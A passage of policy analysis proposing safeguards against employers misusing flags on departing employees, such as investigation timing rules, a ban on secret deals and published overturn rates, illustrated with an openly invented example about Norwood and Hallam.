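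A rule on timing would make this harder. The company would have to show when it found the evidence and when it opened its investigation, so a reviewer could compare those dates with the employee's resignation or complaint. An investigation that began the day after a resignation wouldn't prove bad faith, since many companies routinely check a departing employee's downloads. But the company should then have to show that it checks everyone who leaves, including people who haven't complained and aren't joining a rival.

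The British ban on secret deals would help here too, because it would stop Norwood from offering Hallam a clean reference in exchange for silence about its security.

Companies should also have to publish how many people they flag and how often reviewers overturn those flags, and they should face penalties for deliberately false entries. The published figures would take a long time to reveal abuse. In the invented example, employers make about 30 flags a year before review, or an average of five each if they all come from the six companies in the Forum's agreement. A company that used one flag a year to punish a critic could do so for several years before its record looked different from that of an honest but unlucky company.
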